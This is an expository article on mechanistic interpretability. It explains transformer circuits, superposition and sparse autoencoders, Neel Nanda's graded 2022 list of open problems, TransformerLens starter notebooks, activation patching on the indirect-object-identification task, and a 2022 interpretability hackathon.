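# Open-problem lists with starter code as a way into mechanistic interpretability

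## Background: the field and what a problem list offers a newcomer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by reverse engineering its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't explain why the finished weights work. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this work would explain known safety problems in language models and help researchers anticipate problems in models not yet built.

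In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, began publishing "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (the 2022 list), a sequence of posts on unsolved problems for people new to the field. Other lists followed. To work on the problems in these lists, newcomers need to know a small set of concepts, most of which describe the parts of one kind of network.

### Inside a transformer

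That network is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

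Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head picks up and how it writes the result. The shares come from matching a "query" vector at position $i$ against a "key" vector at each position it can draw on. So a researcher can study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

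MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness of their work.

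An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that it relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records the previous token at each position. The induction head uses these records to find the position just after the earlier "cat" and copy the token at that position.

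### A circuit: indirect object identification

Induction heads are a small example of a circuit, a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe a much larger circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a public language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next token is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

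Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this. They started at the output and worked backwards, using a form of activation patching (copying internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another) to see which heads mattered at each stage. In the order in which the model computes, the steps are these:

- At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write down its position. *Induction heads* supply the same signal by another route, with help from *previous token heads*, which have marked the word after the first "John".
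- At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) pick up that signal from the second "John". They write it into the queries of the next group of heads and so turn those heads' attention away from "John".
- Also at "to", three *name mover heads* attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The two remaining classes are stranger. *Negative name mover heads* push against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging keeps the model from being confidently wrong. *Backup name mover heads* do little until the ordinary name movers are disabled, and then they take over. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every name mover at once, the margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%. Deleting a part and measuring the damage can therefore understate its importance.

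To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information the task needs. The full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 logits on average, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and checks that the two still behave alike. Removing random sets of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task when all of them after the first were switched off.

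If the model works by detecting duplicates, as the explanation claims, then repeating Mary's name as well should confuse it. With her name repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. IOI has nonetheless remained a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again in GPT-2 Small, partly because a single token shows whether the model succeeded and partly because there is earlier circuit work to compare against.

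### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The IOI circuit is a diagram of attention heads, and it doesn't show what information passes between them. Researchers describe that information in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (its internal values on a given input). The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

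In language models, neurons that stand for a single feature seem to be rare. Many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another as a result. A space of $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

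Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy models, very small networks that researchers study because they are easier to understand. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were present most of the time. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

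An ideal pentagon of feature directions shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of 0. The two farther directions give about −0.81, and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes those readings. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the false readings at the neighbours, but it lowers the true feature's reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same tradeoff, in which a nonlinear decoder suppresses interference but also shrinks the real values. The subtraction fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are present at once, because their interference adds up to 0.62 and some of it remains, which seldom happens if features are rare.

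Toy models come with a known list of features, and real models do not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the list. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ goes in, the SAE computes coefficients $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$, and the output is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$, where the dictionary directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ are the rows of $M$. Training minimises

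$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the coefficients so that every direction in use increases the loss. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could copy the input in countless ways, few of them meaningful. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, and raising it makes the descriptions sparser but the copies worse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a training loss with the same two parts.

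To test whether the directions were meaningful, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each one from sample texts, then use the description to predict where it would be active in other texts. SAE directions scored well above neurons and the other decompositions they tried, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. The absolute scores were modest, with correlations between predicted and actual activity ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five directions in one dictionary. On the IOI task, they could move the model's output a given distance by editing fewer SAE directions than principal components, the standard statistical alternative.

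### What makes a problem list

A newcomer who has learned all this still needs a problem to work on. A problem list is a published set of unsolved research questions offered for others to work on. The lists discussed here come with starter code, and in their full form each entry has four parts: a stated problem, a suggested model and tool, an estimate of difficulty or time, and code that runs. For example, one project that Nanda recommended to beginners is to look for the IOI circuit in models other than GPT-2 Small. The models are public, and TransformerLens, Nanda's software library, loads them and exposes their activations. The 2022 list grades its problems from A (easiest) to D (hardest). A demonstration notebook contains an analysis that the newcomer can copy and change.

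Older forms of guidance each lack some of this. A tutorial has the code and often the time estimate, but somebody already knows the answer. Nanda's exercise on building GPT-2 from scratch, for example, supplies a template notebook with tests and takes two to eight hours. It teaches a good deal but doesn't lead to a new finding. A survey describes what others have found and how. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), intended partly as a guide for newcomers, is one example. Surveys may point out gaps, but they seldom estimate how long a gap would take to fill or include a notebook. The same is true of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), even though it is a survey of gaps. A research agenda also states problems and argues for their importance, but it usually describes work for a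 team over years, without indicating which part a beginner could finish.

The boundaries are not sharp. OpenAI wrote the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with researchers at Google Brain, Berkeley and Stanford, and its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), noted that some of the problems were already making their way into Gym, OpenAI's library of test environments. OpenAI also ran something close to a graded problem list for machine learning at large. In *Requests for Research*, it observed that learning the techniques had become easy but knowing which problems were worth working on had not, and it asked solvers to link their write-ups under the problem. The successor, *Requests for Research 2.0*, graded problems by stars, opened with solved warm-ups and credited the original list with several papers.

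### Why the field looked open to beginners in 2022

A list of this kind is only useful in a field where an outsider can make progress without a laboratory. Nanda argued that mechanistic interpretability was such a field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which Nanda wrote for a weekend hackathon, points out that a person can work in a browser notebook with a free graphics processor, using code copied from a demonstration and a fairly small model that someone else has trained. Studying a small model costs far less than training a large one, and a simple experiment finishes in minutes, so a beginner can learn that an idea is wrong the same afternoon.

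Researchers had also made discoveries in the small models that newcomers practiced on. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and the IOI circuit came from GPT-2 Small. A student with a free notebook could open the same model that professionals had published on, which is unusual in machine learning.

The field also had few professionals. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarised discussions among researchers at five organisations (Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind) and some independents. No count of the field alone seems to exist for that year, but *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a 2022 figure of about 300 people working to reduce existential risk from AI, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Interpretability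 researchers with that motive were a fraction of the 300. With so few researchers, easy questions could plausibly go unanswered because nobody had tried them.

Much of this case comes from people who were recruiting. In a guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith wrote that people wildly overestimate the core skills they need, and Nanda called his own enthusiasm for the field extremely biased. In his hackathon guide, though, he wrote that the bar for entry was lower than elsewhere in AI alignment but still far from zero. He told participants who chose to analyse small language models not to expect to finish anything in a weekend. Toy models of superposition require the least knowledge of transformers, but he warned that it is easy to find something striking in them that has no bearing on real networks.

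## The 2022 list: what it contained and how it graded problems

Nanda's 2022 list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is a series of blog posts. It begins with a guide to the basic skills and an introduction, followed by one post on each of nine research areas. *Transformer Circuits*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, dates the introduction to 28 December 2022 and the sixth area post to 6 January 2023, so most of the list came out in ten days.

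Nanda wrote the list mainly for people new to the field who wanted an idea of where to start, so he chose concrete problems on which he thought it would be easiest to make headway. He added that many directions that could have a large impact were less concrete, and that he had not focused on those. The list is therefore a poor guide to what he thought mattered most in the field. He told readers to pick a problem that excited them, try to make progress, and be happy even if all they did was learn a lot.

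### The nine categories

The introduction sets out four parts for each post: motivation, tips, resources and problems. Nanda followed this structure loosely. *200 COP in MI: Image Model Interpretability*, for example, has no tips ("COP" stands for "concrete open problems"). The motivation parts are long because he wanted them to give an overview of the field to someone who read nothing else.

The series starts with toy language models. Nanda trained and released twelve of them, with one to four layers, some without MLPs. He argues for studying them by pointing to induction heads, which researchers first found in a two-layer model and then in every larger model they checked. One problem is to fully work out what a single neuron in a one-layer model does. Such neurons should be among the easiest to understand, because their output goes straight into the logits and no later layer uses it. Even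 so, Nanda knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in any transformer.

The second category, circuits in the wild, covers models not designed to be easy to interpret, such as GPT-2 Small. Nanda counted maybe three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. Several problems extend the IOI work. One is to work out what the MLP layers after the first contribute to the task.

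For the algorithmic problems, the newcomer usually also trains the model, on an artificial task such as sorting a list. The models are tiny and the researcher knows the right answer to every input, which makes a wrong explanation easier to catch. Nanda's example was a one-layer transformer that had learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by converting the numbers to angles and combining rotations. He was less excited about this category than about some others, but thought it was a great place to start and practise.

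Some of the superposition problems vary the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, for instance by replacing the ReLU with a different function. The others test predictions from those toy models in real language models. For example, GPT-2 relies heavily on positional information, so the theory predicts that this information should have its own dimensions, free of interference, and the problem is to check whether it does.

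*200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics* covers the fifth category, how models change during training. Induction heads form so suddenly that they leave a visible bump in the loss curve, and many of the problems involve looking for other sudden changes. Nanda thought that understanding training might not be necessary for understanding the finished model, and he saw a risk that surface-level insights would help people build better models faster without helping them understand how the models work.

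The sixth category is techniques and tooling. *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation* starts from the difficulty of finding a circuit among an enormous number of possible ones and then verifying it, in a field with no established toolkit. Some problems involve finding cases where an existing method breaks. Backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit already break the method of deleting a head and measuring the damage, and Nanda wanted to know whether induction heads have backups too. Other problems are closer to engineering, such as building automatic detectors for known kinds of head or software that compares the internals of two models.

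Nanda said he was not an expert in the next two categories, image models and reinforcement learning. Much of the field's early work was on image models, and in one case researchers understood a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters well enough to write its weights by hand and recover most of the original performance. Few people had worked on the questions in Nanda's image post, and many were still open, but he guessed that, other things being equal, extra effort should go to language models. *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* covers agents, which are models that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Nanda knew of two main papers that had tried to reverse engineer such models, and he thought the area was plausibly a bad choice for a first project.

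The last category, learned features, needs the least preparation. Nanda had built a website, Neuroscope, that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in several language models. A beginner reads the texts, guesses what the neuron responds to, and tests the guess on new text. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters, and Nanda wanted a catalogue of what their neurons represent.

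### The grades

Each problem has a letter:

- A is a good beginner problem, which Nanda guessed would take a few days to two weeks after some study.
- B is approachable for a beginner but substantial. It would take at least several weeks, though partial progress should be much easier.
- C is harder or fuzzier. It could fill a two-to-three-month internship, and he didn't recommend it to someone just starting out.
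- D is exciting and ambitious but only a rough idea, and the researcher would have to do significant work to scope and plan the project.

A range such as B–C means that the problem has an easy and a hard version, or a lot of room to go deeper. A star marks a problem that Nanda found exciting. He called the grades very rough subjective guesses, especially the time estimates, and said that the stars reflected only his own taste. The stars don't narrow the choice much, since 17 of the 21 numbered problems in the reinforcement learning post have one. Nanda also warned in that post that he had partly adjusted the grades to the category, and that a B in reinforcement learning was probably harder than a B elsewhere.

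Jay Bailey put the problems into a public tracking spreadsheet, with columns for existing work and work in progress. A copy on the document site Coda has 339 numbered entries, well over the 200 in the list's title.

| Category | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Circuits in real models | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
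| Superposition | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| Training dynamics | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 |
| Techniques and tooling | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 |
| Image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Learned features | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
| All | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 | 339 |

*Card View for COP*, another page of the Coda document, shows the same nine category totals.

Half of the entries are B problems, so the typical item was several weeks' work. Only 64, about a fifth, are A problems. Of those, 25 are in learned features, where many amount to "look for a neuron that does this", which leaves 39 short projects on other topics.

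The table is not exact, because the Coda copy doesn't match the posts entry for entry. The copy splits some problems into several. For instance, Nanda followed the problem of how a model turns a name into an email address with an unnumbered harder version, and the copy lists the two separately. Where the numbering can be compared, such splitting accounts for little of the excess over 200. The training problems end at 5.37 in the posts and 5.38 in the copy, the reinforcement learning problems end at 8.21 in the posts and 8.22 in the copy, and the image problems end at 7.18 in both.

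The letters are a bigger source of error. The copy reduces every range to one letter without a consistent rule, so some B–C problems became B and others C. This is why two rows show zero for A. Nanda gave A–B to an image problem that involves browsing a model for interesting circuits, and A–D to an open invitation to pick any reinforcement learning paper, but the copy lists both as B. It also changes one training problem from C–D to A, which looks like a mistake, and leaves out the stars.

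### One problem of each grade

The numbers below are those of the Coda copy. The last two problems are one lower in Nanda's posts, 8.14 and 5.31.

#### A: the larger of two numbers (3.5)

The entry is a single line: interpret a model trained to take the minimum or maximum of two integers. The newcomer trains a very small transformer on pairs of numbers until it reliably outputs, say, the larger, and then explains how its weights compute the answer. For all the algorithmic problems, Nanda advised thinking first about how one would set the weights by hand, and checking that the next smallest model can't do the task as well.

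For the maximum, one hypothesis needs only a single attention head. Suppose that the head gives each number $n$ an attention score $s(n)$. Between the two inputs $a$ and $b$, the share of attention that goes to $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{s(b)}}$$

If $s(n)$ rises with $n$, the larger number always gets more than half. If the head also copies whatever it attends to into the output, the larger number ends up with the higher logit. An answer to 3.5 would combine an account like this with measurements that could have refuted it. The newcomer can read $s(n)$ off the weights for every $n$ and, with numbers from 0 to 99, can run the model on all 10,000 pairs. If 58 scored lower than 57, the hypothesis would predict a wrong answer on that pair, so a model that still got it right would have to be doing something more.

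#### B: three-letter acronyms (2.4)

Given the text "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", GPT-2 Small is pretty good at continuing with "RFU". Nanda starred the problem of finding out how it does this. The newcomer can't choose the model's size or training here, and has to find which of its 144 attention heads matter.

An answer would be a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues drew for IOI, showing which heads find the initials of the three words, how the model keeps them in order, and why it doesn't simply repeat "ACG", the only acronym so far in the prompt. Nanda's general tips suggest that a newcomer start by writing a second prompt that is identical except that it replaces "Ringmaster" with a word that has a different initial and the same number of tokens. The difference between the logits of the two possible first letters then measures the behaviour,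 and activation patching shows which heads carry the initial.

He also advised choosing tasks with a one-token answer, but an acronym may take several tokens, and a different, simpler mechanism may produce the tokens after the first. A newcomer could reasonably explain only the first letter, which is the sort of partial progress the B grade allows for.

#### C: does a model-free agent plan? (8.15)

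A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward without a built-in model of its environment for looking ahead. Guez and colleagues trained such agents and found some evidence that they learned to plan anyway. The problem, which has no star, is to train a small version and examine its internals for evidence that it does or doesn't plan.

Nanda wanted to know in general whether game-playing agents model their environment or are just big bundles of heuristics. Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent plans, because a large enough collection of heuristics can look like foresight. Evidence for planning would be internal activity that encodes moves before the agent makes them, and that changes those moves in the expected way when a researcher edits it. Evidence against planning would be that features of the current position are enough to account for every choice.

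Nanda suggested starting with two nearly identical situations in which the agent acts differently, so that most of its activity cancels out in the comparison. He also suggested thinking of the network as parts that process the input, parts that analyse it and parts that turn the result into an action. Any planning should happen in the middle parts. The researcher has to train the agent first, and also has to decide what would count as a plan. That decision is a large part of why the problem is fuzzier than the acronym one, where everyone agrees on what the model does and only the mechanism is unknown.

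#### D: are scaling laws made of sudden changes? (5.32)

Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly a power law, as the model, its data or its computation grows. But circuits such as induction heads can form abruptly. The starred hypothesis in the training dynamics post is that models go through many tiny, sudden changes, which average out to a smooth curve. Nanda predicted that most circuits form suddenly, but that this doesn't show in the loss curve because each one contributes so little.

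The arithmetic is simple enough. Say that circuit $k$ forms at training step $t_k$ and lowers the average loss by $\delta_k$. The loss at step $t$ is then the final loss plus everything still to be gained:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{end}} + \sum_{k:\, t_k > t} \delta_k$$

Each term vanishes all at once, but if there are thousands of them, all small and well spread out, the total appears to fall smoothly. A power law requires a further assumption about the terms' sizes. If a model learns the most valuable circuits first and the $k$-th reduces the loss by $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss remaining after $n$ circuits is about $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, which is a power law in $n$. A full answer would have to show both that real circuits form suddenly and that their sizes roughly follow this pattern.

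Researchers at Stanford had already trained five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each from a different random start, and released 600 training snapshots of each. The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI came with 143 each. But there was no definition of "sudden". Nanda pointed out that a change looks sharper in accuracy than in loss, because an answer flips from wrong to right while its probability may have been climbing steadily, and that a logarithmic time axis makes the change look sharper still. He recommended plotting both measures on both linear and logarithmic time axes.

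The average loss curve can't settle the question either, because any smooth decline can be written as a sum of small enough steps. The researcher would have to measure the loss on particular kinds of token and match each drop to a circuit that formed at that moment. If most of the improvement stayed gradual however finely the researcher divided the text, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Whoever takes on the problem has to decide how finely to divide the text, how many circuits to trace and what share of the loss those circuits must explain.

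## Starter code and weekend hackathons, 2022 and 2023

Someone who had picked a problem from the 2022 list still had to measure something inside a model. At the time, there were excellent public libraries for training and running language models, but few public tools for reading or changing a value partway through a run. Nanda had this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool named Garcon, and started working independently. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he writes that the state of public tooling left him "extremely frustrated". So he wrote a library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens.

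### TransformerLens and its notebooks

The main demo is a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with short blocks of code readers can run and edit. It opens in Colab, Google's notebook service, so newcomers can work on a copy without installing anything on their own computers. It teaches three basic operations.

Loading a model takes one line, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")`. The library gives more than 40 public models the same internal layout, so code written for one usually works on another once the model name is changed. Nanda used this shared layout to score every attention head in about 40 models for induction behaviour.

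Caching means running the model on a text and keeping every intermediate value. For a 33-token sentence, the demo retrieves the first layer's attention patterns as 12 grids of 33 by 33 numbers, one per head. Each grid shows what share of each token's attention goes to each token before it.

A hook is a function that the user attaches to a chosen point in the model. When the run reaches that point, the function receives the current value and can return a different one, which the later layers then use. For example, a user can switch off a head by replacing its values with zeros. Hooks stay attached until removed, so a hook left behind by a crash can distort the next experiment.

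Nanda recommended copying from a second notebook for actual research. This was TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which repeats much of the IOI analysis with short, general-purpose code. Others reused it. For example, a post on EleutherAI's blog adapts it to a version of GPT-2 that the author had trained to write negative film reviews. Stefan Heimersheim's *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) runs an experiment of the same type in 50 lines of code or less.

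### Small models and Neuroscope

The twelve toy language models that Nanda trained load in the same way, under names such as `solu-1l`. They have fewer components to search. In a model without MLPs, for instance, the heads in the last layer can only affect the output directly, so a researcher can read their effect from the logits.

A beginner can load a model easily and still not know what to study in it. One newcomer who had opened the one-layer model told Nanda they felt a bit lost, because the IOI notebook came with a specific behaviour to measure and this model did not. Nanda suggested running the model on a lot of text until they found a task it did fairly consistently, then applying the notebook's methods to that task.

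His other suggestion was to browse Neuroscope, which has a page for each neuron showing the texts that activate it most. Neuron 456 in the one-layer model, for example, responds to "the" after "love", apparently in comments on arts and crafts blogs. A newcomer can test a guess about a neuron by typing new sentences into an interactive version. Nanda's quickstart guide for the January 2023 hackathon suggests Neuroscope to people who want to write little code.

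It is easy to misjudge what a neuron responds to from the texts that activate it most strongly. Nanda warned that a beginner may settle on "cutlery" for a neuron that responds only to forks, or on "romance novels" for one that responds to fiction in general, if the sample was mostly romances. Michelle Lo had the same problem in a weekend project that used GPT-3 to describe neurons automatically. Nanda looked up one of the neurons and found that it responded to something much more specific than the description, the "1" in "Page: 1" in one document format. The top texts also show only the strongest responses, and a neuron may respond more weakly to something unrelated.

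Choosing a neuron to study was also a problem. One hackathon team that didn't know where to start built *Interactive Layerscope*, which displays a whole layer's activity at once. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia, a larger site than Neuroscope, began in the summer of 2023 and used Neuroscope as one of its early data sources. By November 2026, it offered 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

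### Measuring one attention head

Most problems about circuits begin with finding out which parts of the model matter. Activation patching can measure this by copying internal values from one run into another, and the IOI task is a worked example.

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

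The measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" after the last word. This definition is the same on every run, so LD should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a part of the model that detects that a name should come next, does not change LD.

To score one head, the researcher takes these steps:

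1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save the head's output and record $LD_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $LD_{\text{corrupted}}$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with a hook that replaces the head's output with the saved one. Let the later layers compute from it, and record $LD_{\text{patched}}$.
4. Work out how much of the gap the patch closed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

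If the clean, corrupted and patched values are 3, −3 and 1.5, the score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

A loop repeats steps 3 and 4 for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. The exploratory notebook uses eight prompts in four pairs. Each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted, giving averages of 3.55 and −3.55. This swapping cancels out the model's built-in preference for "John", the more common name. The main demo uses a single pair and gets 4.28 on the prompt where "John" is right, but 2.74 in favour of "Mary" on the other.

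Only a few heads stood out, in layers 3 to 6, 7 to 8, and 9 to 11. Nanda then separately patched where each head attends and what it copies. The early and late groups mattered for where they attended, and the middle group for what it copied. This fits the order of duplicate detection, S-inhibition and name moving in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Nanda missed several minor heads and all of the backup name movers.

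### How the score can mislead

A score of 0.75 means that, on these prompts, the head's clean output is enough to close three quarters of the gap. The head itself need not have contributed three quarters of the computation, because its saved output includes whatever earlier layers had computed on the clean prompt. The scores of different heads therefore overlap and need not add up to 1. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the experiment tracks where information about the second name travels, not what the model computes with it. A model that copied the name to the end of the sentence before detecting the repetition could produce a similar map.

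The score also doesn't show that the model needs the head. In the exploratory notebook, the most important name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (both numbered from 0), directly contributes 2.99 of the average LD of 3.55. Setting its output to zero at the last word lowered the LD only to 2.92, rather than to the roughly 0.6 left after subtracting its contribution. A backup head in the next layer had increased its contribution by about 0.8, and a negative name mover's contribution had become less negative by about 1. Measuring the head's importance by the effect of removing it would therefore give 0.63, about a fifth of its direct contribution.

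Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such backups to an OR gate. If either of two heads can do a job, repairing one in the corrupted run restores the answer, and breaking only one in the clean run leaves the answer intact. If the job takes both heads, as in an AND gate, breaking either one loses the answer, and repairing only one doesn't restore it. Patching clean values into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a part is sufficient, and patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. In practice, backups usually compensate only in part, so an important head tends to show up in both tests.

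A patch can even get a high score by damaging the model. On the corrupted prompt the model strongly favours "John", so a patch that scrambles its later layers will weaken that preference. If the patched model has no preference between the names, its LD is 0. With the values above, the score is (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to see whether "Mary" went up or "John" merely went down.

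### What the code left to the researcher

TransformerLens removed much of the work unrelated to the research question: setting up a computer, learning how each model names its parts, and writing code to save or replace internal values. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda said the library had significantly increased his own rate of research. He aimed to make the gap between having an idea and seeing a result as small as possible.

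The researcher still had to come up with the idea. Before running anything in his notebook, Nanda works through two ways a model might do IOI. An MLP layer might delete the repeated name after attention heads have gathered all the names, or something might stop the heads from attending to the repeated name at all. These predict different results, since in the second case attention heads that look at "Mary" should supply most of the final preference. Nanda admits that this is cheating, because he already knew the answer. He warns beginners against collecting data with no hypothesis and against clinging to a hypothesis after the data has gone against it.

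Ruling out other explanations depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In both prompts above, "John" comes before "Mary" in the opening clause, so the experiment can't distinguish a head that tracks the name from one that tracks its position. Swapping the order of the names would help. The library will run any pair of prompts, and a badly chosen pair produces a heat map that looks as convincing as one from a good pair.

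There is no set stopping point either. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to find parts that might matter, from confirmatory patching, in which the researcher disrupts everything outside the proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts and checks that the behaviour survives. They consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the parts more impressive than 90% with 10%, but they set no threshold for success, so the researcher has to decide how much is enough. In his own notebook, Nanda skips the rigorous tests and ends by asking the reader to work out why the backup heads change their behaviour.

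Starter code needs checking even when it runs. In the TransformerLens main demo's example of switching off a head, the text refers to head 7, but the code switches off head 8. The loss, the model's prediction error, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. In an early copy of the notebook, with the same hook and sentence, it rises only to 4.12. Neither copy explains the difference, so a beginner adapting the example could not tell which figure to trust.

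### The November 2022 hackathon

Apart Research, which runs research hackathons on AI safety, tried giving beginners starter code before the 2022 list existed. Its Interpretability Hackathon ran from 11 to 13 November 2022, online and in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. The organisers supplied code templates, Nanda gave an introductory talk on EasyTransformer, and each team handed in a short report.

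Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* drew 147 sign-ups, and about 70 people submitted work. Its event page shows 25 entries and 217 ratings. Participants rated one another's projects on five criteria, and Nanda and Esben Kran, an organiser, chose the winners, who shared $2,200. In a survey afterwards, 28 people put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. This is weak evidence that the hackathon recruited people to the field, because most participants didn't answer and nobody had yet had time to act on their intentions.

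Some entries closely resemble problems Nanda published six weeks later. One looked at how a transformer finds the minimum of a list, and another looked at IOI in a different copy of GPT-2 Small. Nanda co-hosted the event, so the entries and the published problems could have influenced each other, but beginners were clearly doing this kind of project without a numbered list of problems.

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied the backup heads. Setting a head's output to zero is an unnatural intervention, and the backup behaviour might have been a reaction to that. The team disabled the heads in several different ways and found similar backup behaviour each time. They also found "backup backup heads", which take over when the backups are disabled too. Nanda called this finding hilarious and fascinating, and said he most wanted to know why the heads react as they do.

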